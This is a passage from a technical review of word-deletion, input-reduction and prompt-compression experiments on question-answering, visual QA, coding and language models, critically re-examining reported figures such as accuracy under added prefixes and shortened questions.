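Mudrakarta and colleagues then measured how few words the network needed across a whole dataset. They counted how often each word had the highest attribution in its question and ranked the words by that count. They deleted every word except the top-ranked one from all the questions and measured accuracy, then repeated this with longer lists of kept words, up to 5,305.

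The network was a classifier with 3,000 possible answers and 61.1% accuracy on the VQA validation set. It kept more than 50% of its original accuracy when every word except the top one, "color", was deleted.

Most of that has nothing to do with the word. With empty questions, the network already kept 44.3% of its accuracy, or about 27 points out of 61. Half of the original accuracy is about 30.5 points, so "color" contributed about 3.5 points, or slightly more. Measured against what the full questions add to the images, that is about a tenth:

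(50 − 44.3) / (100 − 44.3) ≈ 0.10

The size of this gain is unsurprising. According to Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 9% of the questions in the dataset begin with "what color". Questions without the word "color" became empty in this test, so their scores could not improve. One of the 2015 networks scored 43.5% on "what color" questions given the full question and the image. If the newer network did equally well from the single word "color" and scored almost nothing on these questions without it, overall accuracy would rise by about 3.9 points. The test suggests that "color" and an image are nearly enough for a typical colour question, but it does not show that one word is enough for half of the questions.

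Mudrakarta and colleagues also infer from the 44.3% score on empty questions that the network relies largely on the image. The score cannot establish this, since always answering "yes" did slightly better in the 2015 tests, although on a different part of the dataset. In 2016, Agrawal and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about CNN+LSTM and ATT. They replaced either the image or the question with an average and found that restoring the question changed about 40% more answers than restoring the image.

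The next words on the list were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that the network uses such words to identify the type of answer and then picks a likely answer of that type for the image. This is plausible, but the ranking also favours common words. A word that occurs in 100,000 questions and has the highest attribution in a tenth of them outranks a word that occurs in 500 questions and has it in all of them.

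### Function words in questions about tables

The same team tested Neural Programmer, a network that answers questions about tables from Wikipedia. It turns each question into a short program of four operations, such as picking the first row or the highest value, and runs the program on the table. Its accuracy was 33.5%.

Words with little content had too much influence on this model's answers. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered an operation called "next", and removing "at" made the answer wrong. When Mudrakarta and colleagues removed a hand-picked list of such words from the questions, accuracy fell to 28.5%.

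They applied the deletions only to questions that the network had originally answered correctly, so accuracy could only fall. The network lost about 15% of its correct answers, but the net loss could be smaller because the deletions might also have corrected some of its wrong answers. The list also included "only", which affects the meaning of some questions. The result still matters in practice because people often leave such words out when they type a search.

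Neural Programmer also reached half of its accuracy with only five words, together with information about which table columns matched the question. One of the five was a marker that the software adds when part of the question matches the table. With an empty question, 36.9% of the operations it chose were the same as with the full question. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", it chose the first row, which was correct because the table was sorted by gold medals.

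### Replacing the subject and adding a prefix

Mudrakarta and colleagues tested whether the VQA network used the subject of a question by replacing the subject with a noun that consistently received low attribution, such as "childhood", "copyrights" or "tweet". On average over ten such nouns, the network gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

The empty-question baseline implies that at most about 44% of the correct answers could have survived with no question at all, since a correct answer that stays the same is still correct. The rest of the question therefore accounts for much of the 75.6%. The other words may have been enough to find the answer, particularly if the image has one prominent object. But a question about the colour of a "tweet" in a photograph of a bus has no proper answer, and the network had no way to decline. The experimenters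 also made a high figure more likely by picking nouns to which the network barely responded. Replacing "bus" with "car" would be a harder test of whether the network uses the subject.

The opposite error appeared when they added words that should make no difference:

| Words added before the question | Points lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.1% |
| "answer this" | 5.4 | 55.7% |
| "tell me" | 9.8 | 51.3% |
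| "answer this for me" | 11.3 | 49.8% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 25.6 | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | 28.6 | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | 29.4 | 31.7% |

The last three prefixes contain words that the network relies on, such as "many" and "what", and each nearly halves its accuracy. Their combined accuracy is 19% if a question counts as wrong when any of the three causes an incorrect answer. The three milder prefixes together reduce accuracy to 46.9%, so unfamiliar wording alone explains part of the drop. Neural Programmer showed the same pattern, with its accuracy falling from 33.5% to 3.3% under a combination of four phrases.

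The words with high attribution did the most harm in these attacks, which supports the attributions but is not conclusive. Sundararajan and colleagues had found that no such experiment could distinguish errors in the attribution method from errors in the network or the effects of unnatural input. Better evidence comes from reading comprehension, where Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 attempts to mislead a network by adding a sentence to the passage without changing the question. The attempts failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a high-attribution noun or adjective from the question, and 40% of the time otherwise.

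Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, repeated the prefix attacks on VizWiz, a set of blind people's questions about their own photographs. Many of the questions have no answer, and a model can respond "unanswerable". The strongest prefix cut the Pythia network's accuracy from 53% to 38.2%, close to the 35.4% it scored with empty questions, and raised the share of "unanswerable" responses from 58% to 97%. Replacing words with low-attribution ones, as in the subject test, also mostly produced "unanswerable". The 75.6% may therefore be partly due to the earlier network having no such answer to give, although "unanswerable" was already Pythia's most common response to normal questions.

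### Does the overstability test explain early answers?

Mudrakarta and colleagues say their test explains and "intuitively subsumes" the 2016 truncation result. They reason that several of the words with the highest attributions come at the start of a question, so a model that depends on them will often reach its answer early.

The list of words supports this. "What is", "is there" and "how many" are typical openings, and "color" is the second word in questions that begin "what color". These words therefore usually appear in the first half of a question, which would help explain why the 2016 models kept 67% to 74% of their accuracy with half the question.

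Mudrakarta and colleagues' explanation does not account for when the models' answers settled. Their overstability test measures accuracy, while the claim about jumping to conclusions rests on agreement between a model's answers to partial and full questions. CNN+LSTM changed its answer on 60% of questions after the halfway mark, which would be hard to explain if a few early words had determined the answer. The test also used a different network. And the first half of a question often includes informative nouns, such as "surface" in the grass example, so the accuracy retained on half-questions may not come from the generic words. A direct check would delete everything except the generic words from each half-question and see whether the answers stayed the same. Mudrakarta and colleagues did not run this check, so their explanation covers at most part of the accuracy curve.

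### Deleting words from programming problems

Ismailov and Asanova deleted words, regardless of kind or importance, from 50 programming problems on LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. They first removed the worked examples and the limits on input size, then deleted 10% of the remaining tokens in each of ten steps. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

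The paper reports a pass rate of about 85% with the original function name, compared with 65% with a neutral one. It gives the 85% both as the rate at the last step and as the average over all steps, and its step-by-step curves never fall below 80%. Between 8% and 15% of programs had failed before any deletion, so deleting words barely lowered the pass rate with the original name.

Deleting 10% of the remaining tokens at each step leaves about 35% after ten steps (0.9¹⁰). Removing 90%, the loss the paper states, would take 22 steps. The paper seems to count each step as another 10% of the original. It also reports that accuracy with the neutral name collapsed only after at least 80% of the words had been removed, but eight steps, which make 80% by that count, would remove only 57%.

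A third of a long description can hold much more than a third of its information. If each token has a 35% chance of being kept, a word that occurs three times has a 73% chance of remaining at least once (1 − 0.65³). A programming problem often repeats its key terms, whereas a seven-word question about a photograph usually mentions each thing once. Other long prompts are also redundant. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports that an automatic search could remove 65.3% of the characters from prompts containing worked examples without changing the content of the output.

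The problems and the instructions also limit what the result shows about how the models use a description. LeetCode problems and their solutions are public, so the models had probably seen many of them in training, and a fragment may be enough for a model to recall a known solution. Even with the function name replaced, the starter code still gives clues to the task by listing the inputs and their types. The instructions required a program in reply, so a model could not ask for the missing text.

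### Deleting many words compared with changing one

An unchanged program can be correct if the remaining words still identify the task. Ismailov and Asanova therefore added a test in which the program ought to change. They had Claude Sonnet 4 swap one important word in the question, such as "max" for "min", and again ran the new programs against the original tests. A program that passes suggests that the model solved the original problem instead of the changed one.

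With the original function name, 46% of programs still passed after the swaps, compared with about 85% after the deletions. With the neutral name, 34% passed. The models responded much more to a few changed words than to the loss of most of the text, as they should. But if the swaps changed the tasks as intended, the programs that still passed solved a problem that the prompt no longer described.

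The paper presents the 46% as the response to a single swap, but Ismailov and Asanova made up to ten cumulative swaps per problem. By the tenth, fewer than 30% of programs passed the old tests for most models, so the share after one swap must have been higher than 46%. The other 54% did not all adapt correctly. Ismailov and Asanova had no tests for the altered problems, so they could not tell whether a program that failed the old tests had solved the new task or was wrong, as 8% to 15% were before any change.

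## Searching for the shortest question that keeps the answer

The tests so far fix in advance which words to remove, by position, by kind or from a ranking over a whole dataset. A search instead works on each question separately, deleting words for as long as the model's answer stays the same. Feng, Wallace and colleagues introduced this method, called input reduction, in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) and found that one or two remaining words were often enough to keep the answer.

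### The algorithm

Input reduction starts by measuring how much the model's confidence depends on each word. Let a be the model's answer to the full question x, p(a | x) the probability it assigns to that answer, and x₋ᵢ the question without its i-th word. The leave-one-out importance of that word is

g(xᵢ) = p(a | x) − p(a | x₋ᵢ)

If removing a word lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the word's importance is 0.3. A negative value means that the model became more confident without the word.

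The exact calculation takes one extra run of the model for every word. To save time, Feng and colleagues approximate it with a gradient:

g(xᵢ) ≈ eᵢ · ∂p(a | x)/∂eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. The product estimates how far the probability would fall if those numbers shrank to zero and the output kept changing at its current rate. Unlike integrated gradients, this estimate can be wrong where the output has levelled off, but in these experiments it selected the same words for deletion as the exact calculation.

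The search then runs as follows:

1. Record the model's answer to the full question.
2. Compute the importance of every remaining word.
3. Delete the least important word and run the model again.
4. If the answer is the same, return to step 2 with the shorter question. If it has changed, put the word back and stop.

Always deleting the least important word can lead to a dead end, so Feng and colleagues added a beam search, which follows several deletions in parallel. When L words remain, the search tries deleting each of the max(1, min(5, L − 3)) least important words. This gives five candidates for a ten-word question, three for a six-word question, and one for a question of four words or fewer.

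The search deletes words only from the question, leaves the passage or image unchanged, and never uses the correct answer. It accepts only deletions that preserve the model's answer, so the agreement rate and retained accuracy are always 100%. The informative results are the length of the remaining fragment, the model's confidence in its answer, and whether a person could still answer.

### An example of a reduction path

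One SQuAD passage describes two American football teams preparing for the Super Bowl. The Panthers used a practice facility at San Jose State, and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. Feng and colleagues tested DrQA, a reading comprehension network that picks the first and last words of its answer separately and so has two confidence values. It answered "Stanford University" at every step:

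| Words left in the question | Confidence (first word, last word) | Deleted next |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl ? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super ? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
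| Where did practice Super ? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super ? | 0.40, 0.50 | |

The question becomes unanswerable at the first deletion, because without "Broncos" it could be about either team. DrQA's confidence hardly changed then, and dropped only when "Where" was removed five deletions later.

The path shows that removing "Broncos" affected the network's output least, although it is the only word that tells the two teams apart. It doesn't show that the network guessed blindly. A person who received the second line might still lean towards Stanford, since the passage uses "practiced" only for the Broncos.

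### How short the questions became

Feng and colleagues ran the search on SQuAD, VQA and SNLI. In SNLI, a model receives two sentences and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither (neutral). They shortened only the second sentence. The reduced inputs averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. In one example, "What color is the flower?" shrank to "flower?", and the network still answered "yellow".

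To find out whether the fragments made sense, Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group received the original versions and another received the reduced ones. In a separate test, workers chose between each reduced version and a fragment of the same length made of random words from the same question. If they had no preference, they would choose the reduced version about 50% of the time.

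| Task | People, original | People, reduced | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, follows | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the reduced examples lack the information to support any answer is too strong for SNLI. People's accuracy, averaged over the three classes, fell from 69% to 47%, still above the 33% expected from guessing. The pattern of scores suggests that people who were unsure tended to choose "contradicts" or "neutral", which would keep the scores for those two classes high whatever the fragment contained. On VQA, people did prefer the reduced questions to random ones.

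A preference is an indirect measure of what a fragment contains. In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) measured human accuracy instead, using 100 SQuAD questions they had reduced with BERT. People scored 91.2 F1 on the full questions, 41.6 on the reduced ones and 26.5 on random fragments of the same length, so the search had kept some information that people can use.

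On 2,000 SQuAD questions, BERT scored 87.7 F1 on both the full and reduced versions but only 26.4 on random fragments, almost exactly what people scored on random fragments. BERT is not generally good at answering two-word questions. It does well on the reduced ones because the search kept only fragments that preserved its answer. Nobody searched for fragments that people can still answer, so comparing people and models on the reduced questions favors the models.

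### Why a search finds more than a single cut

A truncation test checks only one fragment of each length, the prefix. A ten-word question contains 45 pairs of words, and only one of them is the two-word prefix. If each pair independently had a 5% chance of preserving the answer, the prefix would preserve it 5% of the time, but at least one of the 45 pairs would preserve it 90% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁵).

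Real fragments are not independent, since many share a word, and input reduction doesn't try them all. If it tests every single-word deletion at each step, it examines 54 fragments in going from ten words down to one. But it uses the model's confidence to choose which fragments to pursue, so it can do better than trying fragments at random.

On VQA, half of a question, usually two to five words, preserved the answer in 40% to 49% of cases in the 2016 truncation test. Input reduction preserved it in every case with an average of 2.30 words. The networks were different, but most of the contrast comes from the method. A short reduced question is evidence that some short fragment can preserve the answer, but it is little guide to what happens when a typical part of the question is removed.

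### Sufficient and necessary words

Two properties are easy to confuse, so they need exact definitions. Let S be a set of words from the question, x_S the question reduced to those words in their original order, and a = f(x, c) the answer to the full question.

- S is **sufficient** if f(x_S, c) = a, so that these words alone produce the same answer. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient.
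- A word is **necessary** if f(x₋ᵢ, c) ≠ a, so that deleting it alone changes the answer.

Input reduction finds a set of words sufficient to keep the answer, but these aren't necessarily the words the model relied on when it had the whole question. For example, a simple program could answer questions about the football passage with three rules. If the question names a team, the program returns the first place in the sentence about that team. If the question names no team but contains the word "practice", it returns the place after "practiced at". Otherwise it returns the first place in the passage.

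| Question | Rule that applies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | team | Stanford University |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | "practice" | Stanford University |
| practice | "practice" | Stanford University |
| Where did the Panthers practice for the Super Bowl? | team | San Jose State |
| (no words) | first place | San Jose State |

"Broncos" determines the program's answer to the full question, and replacing it with "Panthers" changes the answer, as it should. But if "Broncos" is deleted, a second rule gives the same answer. Input reduction can therefore end at "practice", a word that had no influence on the original answer. It is unknown whether DrQA works like this program. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" in the full question would help show whether it does, but deleting "Broncos" cannot.

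In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) address part of this problem by looking for several sufficient sets of words. Their method searches for a minimal set that brings the model's output to a fixed threshold τ, masks those words, and searches the remaining text for another set. It stops when the remaining text no longer reaches the threshold. For the program above, it would return both "Broncos" and "practice". Carter and colleagues prove that the method recovers every set when any one of several separate groups of words is enough, and returns a single combined set when the groups are enough only together. In one beer review, they found three separate sets of words that each led a network to predict a high rating for aroma.

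The search also differs from input reduction in that it masks words with an average value instead of deleting them. It continues until every word is masked, then restores the most recently masked words until the output reaches the threshold again. It doesn't stop when confidence first dips because confidence can recover later, and stopping early would miss the shorter set.

If a blank input already reaches the threshold, the method returns no set, since no particular word can be responsible. Input reduction has no such rule, and Longpre and colleagues report that the most common reduced question on SQuAD was the empty string, at 40%. For those questions the passage alone produced the answer, so the result reflects the empty-question baseline more than the model's use of words.

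However, the 40% is hard to reconcile with BERT's score of 26.4 on random fragments. A random fragment of length zero is also empty, so it would preserve the answer too. Even if all of BERT's errors fell among those 40% of questions, they would contribute 27.7 points to that score. Either the 40% comes from another model or set of questions, or the random fragments did not always match the reduced questions in length.

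### Overconfidence as an explanation

Feng and colleagues attribute the short fragments mainly to overconfidence. Training rewards a network for assigning high probability to the right answers, and late in training it can improve its score by becoming more certain without becoming more accurate. Ordinary training doesn't teach it to be less certain about a fragment. Researchers had already found that image classifiers label pure noise with high confidence, and called such inputs "rubbish examples". On Feng and colleagues' account, input reduction turns a valid question into a rubbish example one word at a time, but the network's confidence doesn't drop accordingly.

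Overtraining alone cannot be the cause. When Feng and colleagues ran the search on versions of DrQA saved after each pass through the training data, the early versions gave similar results.

Leave-one-out importance can pick out sensible words in a full question, but repeated deletion ends in nonsense. This is because the importance values apply to one version of the question and can change abruptly after a single deletion. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third.

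Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FrugalPrompt*, express the same difficulty as a bound. If sᵢ is the importance of word i, the harm from deleting a set D of q words is at most

C · Σ sᵢ + (γ/2) · q(q − 1)

where the sum runs over the words in D, C is a constant that links importance to harm, and γ limits how much worse it is to lose two words together than separately. Choosing unimportant words keeps the first term small, but the second depends only on their number and grows roughly with its square. Raiyan and colleagues did not estimate C or γ, so the bound explains why long series of deletions are risky without predicting when they fail.

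### Training models to be uncertain about fragments

If overconfidence is the cause, the natural remedy is to train the network to be unsure about reduced questions. Feng and colleagues reduced every training example, collected the fragments x̃, and continued training to maximise

Σ log p(y | x) + λ Σ H(p(· | x̃))

The first sum rewards correct answers to normal questions. H is the entropy of the network's probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. The weight λ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. The human scores for SNLI below are averages over its three classes.

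| Measure | SQuAD | SNLI | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy on full questions | 77.41 → 78.03 | 85.71 → 85.72 | 61.61 → 61.54 |
| Length after reduction | 2.27 → 4.97 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 2.30 → 2.87 |
| People's accuracy on reduced questions | 31.72 → 51.61 | 47.0 → 48.9 | 40.60 → 51.85 |
| Preference over random fragments | 53.70 → 62.75 | 47.6 → 55.5 | 61.60 → 61.88 |

Before the extra training, the search shortened "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. After the training, the search shortened the question only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on random fragments of the same lengths brought no such improvement, so the fragments had to come from the search.

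Longer fragments are easier for people, so the rise in human accuracy doesn't prove that the networks now keep better words. The preference test controls for length, because the random fragments became longer too. By that measure, the networks kept better words on SQuAD and SNLI. On VQA the preference barely changed, and the extra half-word may account for most of the gain in accuracy.

The remedy also trains a network on the kind of fragment that the test later looks for, so a model whose reduced questions make sense to people is not necessarily a better model. To see whether the remedy helps with anything else, Longpre and colleagues trained BERT in a similar way on six datasets and tested each version on other datasets. The reduced questions again became longer and easier for people, but average F1 fell by 2.7 points on unfamiliar datasets and by 0.6 on passages with misleading sentences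 added. The effects varied a good deal, and training on SQuAD, for instance, improved the score on the misleading passages by 3.1 points.

### Tests of the competing explanations

Longpre and colleagues also tested whether overconfidence explains the short fragments. Other researchers had found that pretrained models such as BERT have more accurate confidence than older networks, so if overconfidence were the cause, BERT's fragments should have been longer, but they were not. Across six datasets, questions averaging 8 to 19 tokens shrank to between 1 and 3 for both BERT and the larger XLNet. In 85% of SQuAD cases, BERT was more confident in its answer to the fragment than in its answer to the full question.

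This is weaker evidence against overconfidence than it appears. The earlier findings concerned complete texts, and a model whose confidence is accurate on those can still be far too sure when given only "news" or "did". The 85% figure suggests such overconfidence, though it is also partly a product of the search, which at each step makes the deletion that leaves confidence highest.

Another possible cause is that the model learned a shortcut from the habits of the people who wrote one dataset's questions. If so, the reduced questions should be useless to a model trained on different data. To check, Longpre and colleagues gave the reduced SQuAD questions to a BERT model trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. It scored 78.2 F1 on the full questions, 61.3 on the reduced ones and 22.8 on random fragments. Over all pairs of datasets, the reduced questions closed 46.6% of the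 gap between random fragments and full questions. Feng and colleagues had found something similar on SNLI, where reduced sentences from one network produced the same prediction in another 81.3% of the time.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that the fragments may carry signals that are useful for answering questions in general, even if people cannot interpret them. But simple word matching could explain their main example, in which a question about the UK's last remaining news cinema shrank to "news" and the passage contains "news cinema" next to the answer. All six datasets take their answers from a passage, so matching a rare word is useful in each of them. Transfer between datasets therefore rules out a quirk of one dataset, but the fragments could still rely on a shortcut that works in all six.

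Carter and colleagues trained two kinds of network on the same beer reviews and found that the words sufficient for one were typically insufficient for the other. One network tended to respond to single words and short phrases such as "delicious", while the other tended to respond to combinations of words further apart.

### Maths word problems

Newcomb and Kalita (2022), in *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers*, applied the search to school arithmetic problems, which are a few sentences long and so leave more words to delete. Their network receives a problem with placeholders in place of the numbers and outputs an equation. For the problems it solved, they could delete a median of 68.1% of the words (mean 62.3%) before the equation became wrong.

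In one problem, Emily collects some cards, her father gives her more, and Bruce has some apples. The question is how many cards Emily has. The shortest version from which the network still produced the right equation contained only the three number placeholders, "Bruce", "apples" and the full stops. This supports Newcomb and Kalita's conclusion that the network does not reason about the events in a problem, because the shortened text describes no events.

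The remaining words are not arbitrary, though. Bruce's apples are the one quantity that doesn't belong in the sum, and deleting "Bruce" as well made the equation wrong. The network may add the numbers by default and use "Bruce" to leave out the third number.

Newcomb and Kalita warn that their network is extremely confident about nearly every input, even when it is wrong. In the Emily problem, its confidence stayed between 0.999993 and 0.999999 through the first eleven deletions. The choice of which word to delete next depended on differences in the sixth decimal place, so the order of deletion is weak evidence of which words mattered.

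### Shortening prompts for language models

Most recent work on shortening prompts for language models aims to save money, since providers charge by the token. These studies usually remove a fixed share of the words and measure accuracy. This gives an average over many fragments of a given length, whereas a search gives the best case. Raiyan and colleagues used a small BERT model to score the importance of every token, kept a fixed share of the most important ones and passed them to a larger model. As controls, they kept random tokens or the least important ones.

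| Tokens kept | Commonsense questions (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) | Maths problems (o3-mini) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.0% | 96.1% |
| 80%, most important | 87.9% | 72.4% |
| 80%, random | 85.0% | 37.3% |
| 80%, least important | 76.4% | 4.0% |
| 50%, most important | 82.7% | 33.2% |
| 50%, random | 71.3% | 5.8% |
| 50%, least important | 62.5% | 1.4% |

On the maths problems, deleting a random fifth of the tokens cut accuracy by more than half. A model that uses the problem should behave this way, because a problem with a missing number usually has no solution. This is compatible with the arithmetic network keeping its answers after losing two thirds of the words, because a search selected those deletions, and in the Emily example it never removed a number. The commonsense scores are harder to interpret. Raiyan and colleagues suspect that the benchmark was in the models' training data, but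 acknowledge that general knowledge or clues in the answer options could also explain the scores.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, also found that scores depend on which words are deleted. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, three older language models averaged 33.7% with full prompts. With half the words deleted, they averaged 29.7% when a compression program called LLMLingua chose the words and 3.0% when the words were chosen at random.

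The study also includes a rough modern counterpart to the 2016 half-question result. On OK-VQA, whose questions about images require outside knowledge, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku averaged 75.8% accuracy with the full question and 49.8% with a random half of its words. They therefore kept 66% of their accuracy, close to the 67% to 74% that the 2016 models kept with the first half of the question. Zhang and colleagues did not test the models without a question, so it is unknown how much of this accuracy they could have reached from the image alone.

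Newer models also lose accuracy on shortened questions. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) filtered the questions of five benchmarks by part of speech and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even the mildest filter, which removed words such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, lowered accuracy. Under stricter filters, accuracy fell to single digits in the worst cases. The mildest filter also failed to save money on most of the commercial models, because they wrote longer answers. GPT-5.4 received 15 fewer tokens per question on average but produced 18 more, and the cost rose by 15%.

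The experiment probably overstates the effect of the missing words at those stricter levels. As Adeyemi and colleagues removed more of the question, they also lowered the limit on answer length, from 400 tokens for full questions to 150 when only nouns and numbers remained, and to 20 at the strictest level. A model that responds to a fragment by writing more may have hit the limit before it reached its answer.

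*Prompt Minimization* (2026) uses a language model to condense a prompt as far as it can, then compares the output it produces with the output of the original prompt. The cycle can repeat. Because the condensed prompt may contain words that the original did not, the method shows how briefly one can state a task but cannot show which of the original words a model used.

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* only deletes text and is closer to input reduction. It uses delta debugging, a technique programmers use to find the smallest input that still triggers a bug. The search splits the text into parts and tests whether one part alone, or the text without one part, still produces the same output. If neither works, it splits the text more finely. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would change the output. The method needs only the model's output, so it also works on models whose probabilities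 are unavailable.

The average reduction of 65.3% comes from a single prompt of 1,749 characters, which six open models used for two test tasks. The search shortened only the worked examples in that prompt and left the test tasks whole. The figure therefore measures how much of the examples was redundant, and does not mean that a model can do without two thirds of a question. The same two tasks were used to check the shortened prompts, so it is unclear whether those prompts would work for other tasks.

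Reductions ranged from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B, and larger models generally needed less text. At a temperature of zero, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible, 22 of the 30 transfers of a minimal prompt to another model produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. Counting the other eight as failures lowers the average to 57%. Qwen-2.5-32B's minimal prompt worked on none of the other five models, although all of their prompts worked on Qwen-2.5-32B.

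## What an unchanged answer shows about the model and the dataset

In the 2016 truncation test, the answer stayed the same in 40% to 49% of cases when the model saw only half of the question. In a search for short fragments, it stays the same every time. An unchanged answer might mean that the dataset does not require the missing words, that the model does not use them, or that the model does not understand the question. Each of these conclusions depends on different premises, and an unchanged answer establishes only some of them.

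### The dataset does not require the words

To show that a dataset's questions can be answered without the removed information, researchers need at least one system that answers the altered questions correctly more often than guessing or a constant answer would. They also have to show that the alteration really removed the information. The agreement rate can't establish either point, because it also counts wrong answers that stay wrong, and those reveal nothing about what the questions require.

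*Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into a rule. If a model answers a question correctly both before and after the tester removes the features that a skill depends on, such as word order, the question does not require that skill. One such model is enough, because it shows that the question can be answered without the skill. A model's failure after the removal does not show that the question requires the skill, since another model might succeed. The rule does not apply to questions that the model got wrong to begin with, so the test needs a fairly strong model.

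The rule is too generous for a single multiple-choice question, because a model without any of the relevant information still picks the right one of four options a quarter of the time. The inference is safe only for a whole set of questions, and only for the part of the score above chance.

Sugawara and colleagues trained BERT-large on ten reading comprehension datasets. In five, the answer is a span of the passage, and the other five are multiple-choice. They applied twelve ablations to the test questions. One reduced the question to its interrogatives ("what", "who", "how"), and another replaced every word of the question and the passage with a part-of-speech label and a number. The others mainly altered the passage, for example by shuffling its words or dropping words such as "because".

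With only the content words of the passage, the model kept 89.2% of its score on average, and it kept 95.4% when the sentences came in random order. Some of the effects were small because the ablation removed little. Dropping causal words lowered the score by 0.4% on average, but in SQuAD v1.1 this removed 1.4 words from a passage of about 148, and a third of the passages contained no causal words.

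The ablation closest to a truncation test is the one that kept only the interrogatives. Sugawara and colleagues also ran the model with no question words at all, which changes how the result looks:

| Dataset | Full question | Interrogatives only | No question words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v1.1 (F1) | 91.5 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| CoQA (F1) | 77.4 | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| RACE (accuracy) | 68.8 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
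| MCTest (accuracy) | 87.8 | 64.1 | 61.6 |
| ARC (accuracy) | 52.7 | 35.6 | 36.6 |

On RACE, a set of exam questions, the model retained 82% of its accuracy with only the question's interrogatives and 81% with no question at all. The interrogatives supplied 1.3 of the 13.4 points that the full question adds, or about a tenth, and the share on MCTest is the same. On ARC, the interrogatives slightly lowered the score. The RACE result is therefore evidence that many of the questions can be answered from the passage and the options, not that "what" is nearly enough.

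The options alone account for some of this. Given only the options, the model scored 34.9% on RACE, about ten points above guessing. Adding the passage raised the score to 55.4%, while adding the question instead raised it only to 41.0%.

In Sen and Saffari's tests on SQuAD 2.0, a model given no question text scored 50.1 by declaring every question unanswerable, which was correct for 5,945 of the 11,873 questions.

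### New models and human readers

A model trained on normal text may fail on shuffled text merely because it has never met any. Sugawara and colleagues therefore trained new models on the altered passages for three of the ablations. The figures are average shares of the original score:

| Passage | Trained on normal text | Trained on altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Content words only | 89.2% | 92.5% |
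| Words shuffled within each sentence | 78.5% | 91.8% |
| Words shuffled across the passage | 61.6% | 80.1% |

The original model's score clearly underestimated how many questions can be solved without word order. Part of the large drop in that score was due to the model itself rather than the questions.

Retraining has its own risk, because the new model can learn from traces of the alteration. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points this out for images, where the positions of the missing pixels can act as a cue. Something similar may have happened on SQuAD 2.0, where the score on unanswerable questions was 79.9 with normal passages and 97.1 for the model trained and tested on fully shuffled ones. Part of the rise may have come from the model answering "unanswerable" more often, since the score on answerable questions fell from 82.6 to 63.6. But the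 shuffling also cut each passage into pieces as long as the correct answer, to keep that answer intact. Unanswerable questions have no correct answer to set the length, so the size of the pieces may have revealed which questions were unanswerable.

Sugawara and colleagues also checked whether people could still solve the altered questions. They took 20 questions from SQuAD v1.1 and 20 from RACE that the model had originally solved, and judged whether the altered text still gave a reasonable basis for the answer.

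| Alteration | SQuAD, people | SQuAD, model | RACE, people | RACE, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words only | 100% | 86.7% | 95% | 90% |
| Words replaced by labels | 70% | 77.6% | 10% | 25% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 70% | 70.5% | 75% | 85% |
| Words shuffled across the passage | 40% | 53.3% | 30% | 75% |

When both people and the model succeed, as with content words, the questions are easy. The gap between 30% and 75% on RACE is more troubling, because it suggests that the model used clues in the options that people don't notice. Guessing can explain the gap between 10% and 25%, since a model that guesses among four options scores 25%, whereas people got credit only when they could justify the answer. With 20 questions, each one is also worth five percentage points.

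Finally, they checked whether a reader could guess what the ablation had removed. If a word can be guessed, a system might solve the question without being given the word, even though the answer depends on it. Readers could guess the missing function words in 55% of the SQuAD questions and 15% of the RACE questions, but the guessable words were never needed for the answer. With no such case among 20 questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. The result is also weak evidence about question fragments, whose missing endings are often both guessable and necessary.

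### Leaving out the whole question or the whole passage

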